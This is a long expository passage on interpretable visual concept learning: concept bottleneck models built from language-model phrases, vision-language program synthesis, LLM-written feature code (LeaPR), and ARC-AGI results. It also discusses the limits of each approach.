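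In *Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025) combine a readable symbol with a learned detector. The concept "left", for example, has a symbol that programs can use and a neural network that recognises the relation in a picture. A reader can see that a program used "left", but not how the network detected the relation. The word "left" itself comes from human language.

Researchers can sometimes work out how a network computes a relation. In 2024, Michael Lepori and colleagues studied large pretrained networks that they had trained further to judge whether two objects were the same or different. The early layers mostly described each object separately, and later layers compared the descriptions. But the researchers had chosen the relation themselves, so they knew what to look for. To interpret a relation a network has developed on its own, someone has to guess what it might be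 and find pairs of objects that could prove the guess wrong.

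## Features proposed by language models

Since 2022, many researchers have used a language model to list the features of a category in words, and a vision-language model to score how well each phrase fits a picture. For a crow, the list might include "black wings" and "a thick beak". Because each feature starts as a phrase, nobody has to work out a name for it. A weighted sum of the scores then gives the category, as in the concept bottleneck models whose lists people write by hand.

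Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the most important features for recognising each category, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader classes it belongs to. From its answers, they removed phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeated another phrase or a category's name, and phrases that CLIP scored low even on the best-matching training pictures. They then trained a new layer on an existing network to reproduce CLIP's scores, and dropped the phrases whose scores it reproduced poorly. The final classifier uses 25 to 35 phrases per category.

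| | Ordinary network | With GPT-3's phrases | Phrases available |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 88.8% | 86.4% | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 categories) | 70.1% | 65.1% | 824 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.3% | 211 |
| Scenes | 48.6% | 43.7% | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4,505 |

The loss is two to five percentage points, and no one had to label any features. But asking a language model what is commonly seen around a category encourages shortcuts, because the obvious answer for a water bird is water. Oikarinen and colleagues did not ask that question about the birds.

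LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) presented in *Language in a Bottle*, chooses its phrases more carefully. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each category, and a second language model splits them into short phrases. From the resulting set $S$, LaBo looks for the 50 phrases $C$ with the highest value of

$$F(C) = \alpha \sum_{c \in C} D(c) + \beta \sum_{s \in S} \max_{c \in C} \phi(s,c)$$

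$D(c)$ is high if CLIP links the phrase $c$ to pictures of only a few categories, and $\phi(s,c)$ is the similarity of phrases $s$ and $c$. The second sum rewards variety. Once the list includes "black wings", adding "dark wings" hardly raises this sum, because the candidates that resemble "dark wings" already have a close match. At each step, LaBo adds the phrase that raises $F$ the most.

Yang and colleagues tested LaBo on 11 image datasets, covering subjects from everyday objects to skin tumours and satellite images. With one labelled picture per category, its accuracy averaged 63.4%, compared with 51.7% for a simple classifier that used CLIP's features directly. With four pictures per category, the two were about equally accurate, and with all the training pictures, LaBo was slightly less accurate (85.7% against 87.4%). The knowledge GPT-3 has learned from text is therefore most useful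 when there are few labelled pictures.

The phrases did much worse when Yang and colleagues had people check the five with the largest weights for a sample of categories. On average, people thought a phrase described 24% of the pictures of its own category, and only 14% of the ten pictures CLIP rated as the best match. Some phrases describe nothing visible. One of the top three for the water lily was that it appears in artworks of ponds, and one for the arctic tern was where it breeds. LaBo still reached 85.1% accuracy with all the training pictures when its phrases were picked at random from GPT-3's candidates.

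### Why meaningless phrases work

If accuracy hardly depends on which phrases the classifier uses, it may not depend on what they mean. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-3's phrases with one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. The classifier identified the birds as well with 512 random phrases as with 512 of GPT-3's, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used only 64 random phrases.

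The number 512 matters because this version of CLIP describes each picture by 512 numbers. It describes each phrase by 512 numbers too, and compares the two lists to get a score. Take a case with two numbers instead of 512. Suppose that a picture is (2, 1) and two meaningless phrases are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the lists number by number and adding up gives the scores:

$$s_1 = 2(0.6) + 1(0.8) = 2, \qquad s_2 = 2(-0.8) + 1(0.6) = -1$$

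Anyone who has the scores can recover the picture's numbers, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) − 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1). So if the first number minus the second separates crows from ravens, a weighted sum of the scores will do the same job. Here it is −0.2*s*₁ − 1.4*s*₂, which comes to 1, the same as 2 − 1. In general, if the rows of a matrix $T$ are the phrases, $\mathbf{v}$ is the picture and $\mathbf{s} = T\mathbf{v}$ are the scores, then

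$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{w}^\top T^{-1})\,\mathbf{s}$$

for any weights $\mathbf{w}$, provided that $T$ has an inverse. Random phrases suit this well because, as Yan and colleagues point out, their lists of numbers are nearly at right angles to each other. The classifier then has all of CLIP's information, and its "explanation" is a weighted list of nonsense.

With 64 random phrases, most of that information is lost. Yan and colleagues also tried phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings". When there were many phrases, these did worse than random words because they are so alike that each adds little. They did better when there were few, since wing colour is at least relevant to birds. LaBo uses 50 phrases for each of 200 bird species, or 10,000 in total, which is far more than random words needed to do as well as sensible ones.

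Removing the most important phrases is one way to look for this extreme form of leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that a classifier that relies on what its concepts mean should quickly get worse without them. It reports that a classifier with purely random "concepts" still identified about 90% of flowers after losing the most important tenth of them. On CIFAR-100, however, the same kind of classifier kept only about 20% accuracy, so the test doesn't always expose a meaningless list.

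Random text can also work for a different reason. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, studied classifiers that need no training because every phrase contains the category's name, as in "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". CLIP scores several such phrases for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest average score. Over eight sets of pictures, the name alone gave 57.3% accuracy. Adding GPT-3's descriptions raised this to 58.6%, and so did adding random words and strings of characters. Most of the accuracy comes from the name, and averaging over several versions of the sentence makes the comparison a little more reliable.

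The descriptions have some effect on CLIP. When Roth and colleagues gave each category the descriptions of another, accuracy fell to 55.0%. Naming a broader class helped more than listing details. Accuracy was 59.0% when they added "food" or "breed" to the name where it applied and used no descriptions. The added word makes clear, for example, whether a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete.

### Shorter lists and better phrases

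A short list of phrases at least rules out the matrix algebra explanation. Yan and colleagues first train a small set of vectors to separate the categories, while keeping them close to the vectors that CLIP produces for real phrases. They then replace each trained vector with the nearest phrase from GPT-3's pool. On 200 bird species, the resulting classifier was right 60.3% of the time with 32 phrases and 64.1% with 400. With only 16 it reached 48.6%, slightly more than a classifier that used human yes-or-no labels for all 312 attributes (47.4%). That comparison favours the phrases, though, because their decimal scores can carry more information than yes-or-no labels.

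Even on a short list, a phrase's score may not depend on the thing it names. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which researchers deleted the part of the picture that a concept refers to, and the scores of label-free models kept 87% to 90% of their value. In 2024, Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues introduced VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to look for each phrase in the training pictures and trains the scores on what the detector finds. This is a stricter check than asking whether CLIP gives a phrase a high score somewhere.

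Saralajew and colleagues tried to prevent this by computing each score from a single small patch of the picture. They used the human list of bird attributes instead of GPT-3's phrases. Another classifier's accuracy at identifying species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the information had come from elsewhere in the picture. But the patches were often wrong. When every bird of a species had the same labels, scores for the body, wings and tail relied on patches of the head.

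In *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics*, Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present ESCHER, which tries to improve the phrases by finding where they fail. It builds up a library over many rounds, an idea they took from systems such as DreamCoder. ESCHER fits a classifier to an initial list of phrases and finds pairs of categories that often appear together among the classifier's top answers. It then prompts a language model for phrases that would tell each pair apart, listing the phrases already tried for that pair and how well they worked. For one pair of similar birds, the new phrases included a metallic green head and neck, which led to the right answer.

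The main test ran for 60 rounds, with up to 50 pairs in each, and used Yan and colleagues' method as the classifier. Sehgal and colleagues also tried asking for three times as many phrases at the start, and running ESCHER with random confusion scores and no record of earlier rounds:

| | Original method | Three times as many phrases | ESCHER without feedback | ESCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 63.3% | 66.1% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
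| Cars | 86.8% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Flowers | 94.8% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 96.9% |

The most striking result is the gain of 20 points on birds, nearly all of which remained when ESCHER picked its pairs without the feedback. Perhaps asking how any two birds differ produces better phrases than asking what one bird looks like. The classifier also keeps its weights from round to round, so longer training may have helped. On cars, by contrast, most of the gain disappeared without the feedback.

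ESCHER helped less when classifiers had little or no training. It added 0.5 to 2 points when the classifier averaged CLIP's scores, but its accuracy on birds (63.3%) was still lower than CLIP's using the species names alone (64.8%). When added to LaBo with eight pictures per category, it lowered accuracy on three of five sets of pictures.

### Searching for a rule in proposed words

All these classifiers add up scores, and most start with the names of the categories. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with only pictures sorted into positive and negative examples and returns a logical rule.

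First, a vision-language model uses the examples to propose symbols for objects, properties and actions. If the positive pictures show birthday cakes with candles, it might propose "birthday cake", "candles", "colourful" and "blow". The model then describes every picture using these symbols. It might describe one picture as a list with two entries, a birthday cake and colourful candles.

A grammar determines how a program can combine the symbols. It includes steps such as these:

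$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bool} &\rightarrow \text{and}(\text{bool}, \text{bool})\\
\text{bool} &\rightarrow \text{exists\_object}(\text{list}, \text{object})\\
\text{list} &\rightarrow \text{get\_objects}(\text{image})\\
\text{object} &\rightarrow \text{birthday cake}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step replaces the term on the left with the expression on the right. Every program starts from "bool", which stands for a yes-or-no answer, so the search never produces a program that returns a number or a list of objects. Repeating these steps can produce "the picture contains a birthday cake and the picture contains candles".

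To decide what to try first, the method gives each symbol $e$ the weight

$$w(e) = \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

where $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ count how often the symbol occurs in the positive and negative examples, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive examples. If "candles" occurs in 5 of 6 positives and 1 of 6 negatives, its weight is 5/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.69. A symbol that occurs once in all twelve pictures gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. A program's weight is the product of the weights of the steps it uses, so longer programs tend to have lower weights.

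The search runs for at most ten seconds and tries programs with high weights first. It returns the program that classifies the most examples correctly, using the weight only to break ties. The supplement to an earlier version, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), compares these weights with equal ones. Equal weights changed the models' average accuracy by at most about one point, and one model did better with them.

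Wüst and colleagues tested five open models on five sets of tasks. Each task has new pictures to classify as positive or negative, so guessing gives 50%. The last two columns give the best and worst change on any one set:

| | Asked directly | With a program | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% | 70.9% | +26.1 | +6.7 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5% | 68.3% | +25.0 | −1.7 |
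| Kimi-VL | 58.5% | 65.5% | +26.1 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.1% | 69.5% | +40.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.4% | 68.9% | +16.1 | −2.2 |

The largest gains were all on CLEVR-Hans3, which has artificial scenes and rules such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere". The gains came mainly from the search. When the models received the same lists of symbols but had to find the rule themselves, they did no better on average than when they received the pictures.

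Kimi-VL lost accuracy on COCOLogic, a set of photographs with rules about which objects appear together. The model often got stuck repeating items when listing what was in a picture. Both Qwen models lost accuracy on Bongard-OpenWorld, where Wüst and colleagues found many wrong labels. In one task, the rule is "gift box with a pink ribbon", but the ribbons in both test pictures are white. A program that fits wrong labels exactly can do worse than a vague verbal description.

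The method also helped OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and they measure the cost:

| | COCOLogic | Tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78.5% | 115,813 | 65.0% | 98,046 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning, with a program | 81.8% | 17,404 | 68.3% | 8,058 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort, with a program | 84.3% | 183,387 | 70.0% | 84,642 |

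The reductions in token use are large, but the differences in accuracy are small and come from one run each. CLEVR-Hans3 has three tasks with 20 test pictures each, so 65.0% and 68.3% correspond to 39 and 41 correct answers out of 60.

#### What people add

A person can read the resulting program and repair it. Some of Qwen3-VL's programs for CLEVR-Hans3 used the colours red and gold, which happened to fit the examples but had nothing to do with the rules. Deleting these two words from the list of symbols raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, or about eight of the 60 pictures. InternVL3 proposed "small" and "large" but often left them out when describing the pictures. After the researchers added functions that query size directly, its accuracy rose to 96%.

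More examples can also correct a rule without a person's help. For "carrying a surfboard", InternVL3-14B's program with 20 examples checked only whether someone was holding something, which was right for 96% of them. With 100 examples, it checked whether someone was holding or standing with a surfboard. Models that Wüst and colleagues asked directly didn't improve with more pictures.

People still write much of the template. They chose the three types of symbol and the functions, and adapted the functions to each set of tasks. For example, COCOLogic includes the rule "a dog or a car, but not both", and its grammar has an "either, but not both" function that the grammars for two of the other sets lack. Wüst and colleagues have made a first attempt at letting the system extend its own functions.

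There are also no functions for spatial relations, so no program can compare the positions of two uprights and find that they don't touch. The model could propose "arch" as an object, but the search would then return "the picture contains an arch", which would be correct but useless as an explanation.

### Asking a model for the rule

A model can also look at the examples and state the rule directly, but this worked badly until recently. In 2024, Wüst and colleagues found that the best vision-language model they tested solved about a fifth of the original Bongard problems. LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, solved none of them in an earlier study that *BMRS* (2026) cites. By 2025, the system of Langenfeld and colleagues could solve about half of them, though it also wrote and tested code. On a version of the problems that uses photographs, the five open models in the table above scored between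 46% and 56% when asked directly, about the same as guessing.

*BMRS* presents 122 new Bongard problems made from satellite and aerial photographs. In one, the pictures on one side show boats and those on the other show aircraft. The solver has to put the rule into words, so guessing is of little use. The problems went to 113 people, each of whom tried up to 20, and to 16 models:

| | Rules found |
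|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% |
| People | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, best open general model | 42.6% |
| LHRS-Bot, best model specialised in such images | 20.5% |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat people in all seven categories of problem, including those about where objects are, on which people scored only 53.3%. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts 93% of the time. Even if every grading mistake had favoured ChatGPT, it would probably still be ahead of people. ChatGPT mentioned another Bongard test by name in one answer, so it may have seen such puzzles in training, but that wouldn't have given it the rules of these new problems. Frontier models can now find many visual rules from twelve pictures without being given a list of features or a grammar.

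Language models may be less reliable at visual perception than at reasoning. BabyVision, a set of 388 visual tasks from January 2026, tests basic skills that need little language, such as tracing a line or spotting a small difference. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of the Gemini model in the table, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%.

Weak perception also limits rule learning, because a model can't infer a feature it failed to detect. In Wüst and colleagues' tests, the programs did worst on the tasks where the models most often failed to propose the right symbols.

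### Borrowed concepts

Whether these methods count as learning without a template depends partly on what the model is given. Label-free bottlenecks and LaBo give GPT-3 the name of the category, which makes the task closer to looking up a template than to learning one. GPT-3 can list the features of a crow because people have written about crows, but it would list few useful features for a category with a made-up name. The models in the Bongard tests get only sorted pictures, so they have to infer the rule, although they express it in words learned from human text.

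People also get most of their concepts from others, which is a good reply to the claim that models using human words learn nothing themselves. Few of us worked out alone how a crow differs from a raven, and someone who recognises their first zebra because they have heard of "a horse with stripes" is using a borrowed definition. If borrowed words ruled out learning, hardly anyone would have learned a visual concept. Models can also combine familiar words into descriptions that nobody has written before, just as people do.

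Language models borrow distinctions that people have already found, which doesn't explain how people found them. Professional chick sexers could tell male chicks from female ones long before Biederman and Shiffrar put the difference into words, and until then a language model would have had no description to repeat. LaBo had a milder version of this problem with flowers, because much of what GPT-3 wrote about them did not describe their appearance. If no doctor has ever described a pattern in a medical scan, a model would have to find it in the images themselves.

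## Visual classifiers written as code by AI

A language model can write a visual detector as ordinary code that measures something in the pixels. The finished classifier runs without the language model or any other neural network, and a person can trace how each feature is computed from the pixels. In contrast, a concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to score "black wings", and a vision-language program uses one to check a picture for candles, and nobody can read how those networks decide.

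Poesia and Sampaio (2025) call such classifiers LeaPR models in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*. Their main method builds a decision tree to classify pictures. Each branching point measures one feature of the picture, which goes left if the result is below a threshold and right otherwise. The path ends at a leaf, which returns the most common category among the training pictures that reached it.

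The usual way to build such a tree, an algorithm from the 1980s called ID3, chooses from a list of features that people supply. LeaPR's version requests new features as it goes:

1. It picks the leaf that accounts for the most mistakes on the training pictures.
2. It sends a language model the comparisons that lead to this leaf and the labels of some pictures in it, and asks for ten new Python functions. Each function takes a picture and returns a number.
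3. It tests the functions on training pictures and discards any that crash, take too long or return something other than an ordinary number.
4. It looks for the function and threshold that best separate the categories in the leaf, and splits the leaf there. It also considers functions written for earlier branching points on the same path.

One common way to measure how well a split separates the categories is entropy,

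$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of a leaf's pictures that belong to category $k$. A leaf with 50 fives and 50 eights has an entropy of 1, and a leaf with only eights has an entropy of 0. Suppose that one function sends 45 eights and 5 fives to the left and the rest to the right. Both new leaves then have an entropy of 0.47. If a function that measures brightness divides them 30 to 20, the entropy is still 0.97, so the program chooses the first function.

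### Counting the ends of lines

In a leaf that contained mostly fives and eights, the best function counted the ends of lines. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote it in 30 lines of Python. According to its description, it counts the ink pixels that have only one other ink pixel among the eight around them. In these two tiny digits, # stands for ink:

```
 5       8

###     .#.
#..     #.#
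##.     .#.
..#     #.#
##.     .#.
```

The 5 has two such pixels, at the top right and the bottom left. Every ink pixel in the 8 has at least two neighbours, so the count for the 8 is 0. Any threshold between 0 and 2 separates the two digits.

But real pen strokes are usually several pixels wide. At the end of a line two pixels wide, each corner pixel has three ink neighbours, so the literal count would be 0 for a 5 as well. The function can work on handwriting only if it thins the strokes first or if enough of them taper to a single pixel. Whether either is true is unclear from the description, so a reader has to check the code.

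The rule about counting loops fails on an 8 with an open top, and this rule does too, because an open 8 has two line ends. But no programmer has to add an exception. The open 8s end up in the same leaf as the 5s, and if there are enough of them, that leaf will have the most mistakes and the program will split it next.

Poesia and Sampaio ran 1,000 rounds of this and kept the functions that the tree used. They then trained a random forest on these features, which is a large group of decision trees that decide together. Theirs had 500 trees. They compared it with neural networks and with a forest that received only the raw pixels:

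| | Handwritten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (neural network) | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-50 (neural network) | 98.7% | 89.5% |
| Forest, features by GPT-5 mini | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Forest, features by GPT-4o mini | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Forest, raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |

GPT-5 mini's features reduced the error rate on digits from 4.4% to 3.1%, but made almost no difference on clothing. GPT-4o mini's features gave worse results than using no features. A forest can already do well on these small, centred pictures using single pixels, so the accuracy of the neural networks is a poor measure of how much the written features contribute.

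The language model was also severely limited because it received no pictures. For a leaf with digits, it received only labels such as 9, 6, 7 and 4, and had to rely on general knowledge to predict how those digits might differ in a small grey image. The method does not rule out giving the pictures to a model that accepts them. The gap between the two models tested here suggests that newer models might also write better functions. A run with GPT-5 mini cost at most five dollars and took between 5 and 24 hours on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

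### Birds on the wrong background

For photographs of birds, Poesia and Sampaio used a second method, which asks a language model for ten functions at a time instead of growing a tree leaf by leaf. It then trains a forest on all the functions so far and calculates how much each contributes. The next request includes the most useful functions and a random selection of the others, along with their scores. The language model thus gets feedback on which features help, but still gets no pictures.

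The classifier had to distinguish land birds from water birds in a collection of images that shows some birds against the wrong background. It correctly identified 100% of the land birds shown on land, but only 84% of those shown on water. Although its features were written as code, it still relied on the background as a shortcut, as ordinary networks do.

It did make the shortcut easier to find. Poesia and Sampaio calculated SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, for the first misclassified picture of a land bird on water. As an invented example, suppose a forest gives the average picture a 25% chance of showing a water bird and gives this picture 75%. Knowing only how green the picture is would raise the estimate from 25% to 45%, and knowing only how colourful it is would raise it to 35%. Greenness therefore adds 20 points if it is considered first and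 40 if it is considered second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30 points. Colourfulness adds 10 points if first and 30 if second, so its SHAP value is 20 points. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between this picture and the average.

For the real bird, these three features had the largest values:

| What the function measures | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Colourfulness in the centre of the picture | 0.044 |
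| Blue compared with green in the centre | 0.042 |
| Share of clearly green pixels in the centre | 0.030 |

The descriptions of the second and third features, which GPT-5 mini wrote along with the code, mention vegetation, so a reader can tell that the classifier was using the background. GPT-5 mini also wrote features meant for the bird itself, such as the share of reddish pixels in the centre, but the classifier did not use them.

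The first feature is harder to interpret because the colour in the centre could belong to the bird or to the water behind it. This ambiguity comes partly from the human-written instructions to the language model, which suggest "center region" as a useful area and define it as the middle half of the picture in each direction, or a quarter of the picture's area. No function in this group finds the bird before measuring its colour.

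LeaPR computes every feature directly from the picture, so its functions can't use each other's results. One function could try to find the bird, but every other function that needed the bird's outline would have to find it again. DreamCoder's commands, however, can use commands it invented earlier. Poesia and Sampaio consider this kind of layering important for harder tasks. With it, a function for "the uprights do not touch" could start from uprights that other functions had already found.

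### Attempts on richer images

An earlier project did build features on top of one another. In 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed that language models should write AI systems as plain code, which people could review change by change like other software. Their prototype recognised one kind of flower in photographs from ImageNet. Small neural networks detected the parts, so it wasn't pure code, but a readable list determined how the parts fitted together. One network detected petals, another detected the disc in the middle, and a third combined their results to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy.

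The complete recogniser was about 76% accurate on a set in which half the pictures showed the flower. An ordinary network with three convolutional layers scored 92%. Splitting the task into parts therefore lowered accuracy by about 16 points, even though the list of parts was short and written by people.

Gédéon and Segerie also had the language model Claude write a list automatically, starting with an example and extending it to account for each training picture. Some results made sense. For instance, Claude connected safety warnings and a construction company's details with posted signs, and posted signs with a temporary fence. But the list grew with every picture, so it was close to the learner Mitchell described in 1980, which can only look up the cases it has stored. Gédéon and Segerie suggested having Claude reorganise the list every so often, which might turn some of those cases into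 general rules.

Coding agents, which can run and correct the programs they write, have since done much better on computer games. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write programs that play games without using neural networks. One of the games was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

Codex first located the paddle, ball and bricks by their colours on the screen, then used this information to work out which of the game's 128 bytes of memory recorded their positions. An early program that read the memory scored 387 points and then got stuck, because the ball kept following the same path without hitting any more bricks. Codex found the problem by inspecting the video and added a rule that varies the aim when the program hasn't scored for a while. After further corrections, the program reached the maximum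 score of 864. Codex then replaced the memory reading with code that finds the objects in the picture by colour, and after some adjustment this version also scored 864.

The agent could see what its code got wrong, but LeaPR's language model could not. Its pictures were also much easier to interpret than the flower recogniser's. The paddle in Breakout has the same shape and colour in every frame, and nothing casts a shadow on it. Codex also wrote screen-reading code for VizDoom, a first-person shooter, but even there the walls and monsters come from a limited set of drawings.

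Weng is otherwise optimistic about such programs, but could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet with pure Python code. Weng would rather have small networks handle perception and code handle the rules, tests and memory. The flower recogniser divides the work in much the same way, and the lowest level is again unreadable.

### Puzzles on a clean grid

Code works best when the input already consists of symbols. Poesia and Sampaio also tried LeaPR on chess, where the functions receive a list of pieces and squares instead of a photograph of the board. When a forest received the raw list, its estimates of who was winning had a correlation of only 0.31 with those of Stockfish, a very strong chess program. With features written by GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.81, slightly better than that of a neural network trained on 250 times as many positions. However, such networks keep improving with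 more data, while LeaPR hardly does.

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a more demanding test of the same kind. François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow, or to keep only the largest object.

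The ARC Prize foundation runs an annual competition on these puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of solving 85% of hidden puzzles with limited computing power. The winning system in 2025 solved 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed the target. Commercial models had already reached the target outside the competition. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July on a separate set of unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

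Some of these systems solve the puzzles without writing code. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports that the 2025 winner was purely neural. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that does write code and came close to the top score, with 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write programs that transform the grids, and test the programs on the examples. A further step inspects the solutions and may revise the answers, so the final answer need not be the output of any one program.

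Case and Danger's own system, AlexNot, shows how much the language model contributes. It searches for short programs without any neural network, and a person can read all its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

#### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of allowed actions, but gets no list of objects, rules or goals. A system scores 100% if it completes every level with no more actions than a typical person needs.

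*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a system that makes a language model write down its own objects and rules. It first turns the coloured cells into objects, properties and relations that it can track. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, compares the predictions with what has happened so far, and revises the program when they disagree. It plans its moves by trying them out in the program.

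This comes closer to learning a vocabulary from scratch than LeaPR does, because playing the game can reveal a bad definition. Suppose the system mistakes a movable block for part of the wall. Its program then predicts that the block will not move, and the first push shows that the prediction is wrong. A function that measures the colour in the centre of a bird photograph is not tested this way.

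The scores depend heavily on the set-up:

| System | Games | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | without Schema | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | with Schema | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | public | with Schema | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | keeps only its own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | also keeps its hidden reasoning | 99.9% |

In the Schema runs, games that scored below 80 were run again with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better score counted. The public games are also easier to prepare for, since developers can look at them while they build a system.

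The two GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its hidden reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December a newer version had reached 100% in that set-up and 70.3% with notes only. In another set-up, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own tools for each game, including programs that read the board. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols.

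It may not help for people to supply such tools. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, had found with an earlier entry that its code-writing model did worse with ready-made tools than when it was left to improvise.

#### What the grid removes

Most of the difficulty of seeing is gone before these systems start. A cell is either red or not, and it keeps exactly the same value until something in the game changes it. The missing relation in the arch, "touches", then takes a few lines:

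```python
def touches(a, b):
    return any(abs(r1 - r2) + abs(c1 - c2) == 1
               for r1, c1 in a for r2, c2 in b)
```

Here `a` and `b` are two blocks, each stored as a list of cells with a row and a column number. The function checks whether any cell of one block lies directly beside, above or below a cell of the other. If every block has its own colour, the program can build each list by collecting cells of the same colour.

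The same function would work on a photograph if something else supplied the two lists. But a red block under a lamp contains hundreds of shades, from nearly white where it reflects the light to nearly black in the shadow. A program that collects pixels of the same colour would break the block into fragments, and one that allows for more variation might merge it with the red block behind it. Even on a grid, two touching red uprights would form a single red shape, so the system has to decide what counts as a block. On a photograph, it has to do this without clear edges.

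The grids also make it easier to recognise a wrong rule. If the answer to a puzzle is a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so a program that produces the correct one is unlikely to have done so by luck. By contrast, a picture labelled "arch" or "not an arch" gives the learner only one bit. A rule that guesses at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting twelve such labels, so a search that tries a million rules will find many that fit by chance.

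The puzzle designers also choose rules that other people can find using basic ideas such as objects and counting. ARC Prize acknowledges that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. High scores on these games are strong evidence that current models can find a rule and write it as code, but weak evidence that they could write a detector for petals.

### Readable code at great length

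Poesia and Sampaio report that their models often contain tens of thousands of lines of code, spread over hundreds of functions. One chess model has up to 50,000 lines. At five seconds per line, a person would take about 69 hours to read it once, and would then have to work out how the functions combine.

The forest makes that second task harder. Each of its 500 trees can make up to 50 comparisons, so classifying a single digit may take 25,000 comparisons. A person can read them all, but the list would be useless for explaining why the forest called the digit an 8. The single tree that LeaPR grows along the way would give a much shorter list, but the reported accuracies are all for forests. Because a forest makes so many comparisons, Poesia and Sampaio needed SHAP values to explain the mistake about the bird. These values summarise the forest's behaviour, and researchers also use them on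 neural networks.

The number of lines is a poor measure of how hard code is to understand. Weng points out that 500 lines in clearly separated parts, with good tests, may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. Gédéon and Segerie defended long programs by comparing them with macOS, which they put at 100 million lines. People maintain software of that size by dividing it into parts that different teams can understand separately.

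LeaPR's functions suit this way of working because each one works independently. A person can check whether the line-end counter finds the ends in a hundred fives without knowing anything about the other functions. The forest combines the features, and the effect of each comparison there depends on those before it. A team responsible for a single tree could not understand the classifier's decisions from that tree alone.

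Most readers would rely on the one-line descriptions instead of the code, and the descriptions can be misleading. One of the published functions for digits is described as measuring the "ratio of edge pixels to the total number of pixels", and a tree tests whether this ratio exceeds 0.344. The code counts a pixel twice if the brightness changes both from left to right and from top to bottom, so the ratio can be as high as 2, and about 17% of the pixels could be enough to pass the test. A reader who saw only the description would conclude that more than a third of the pixels must lie on edges.

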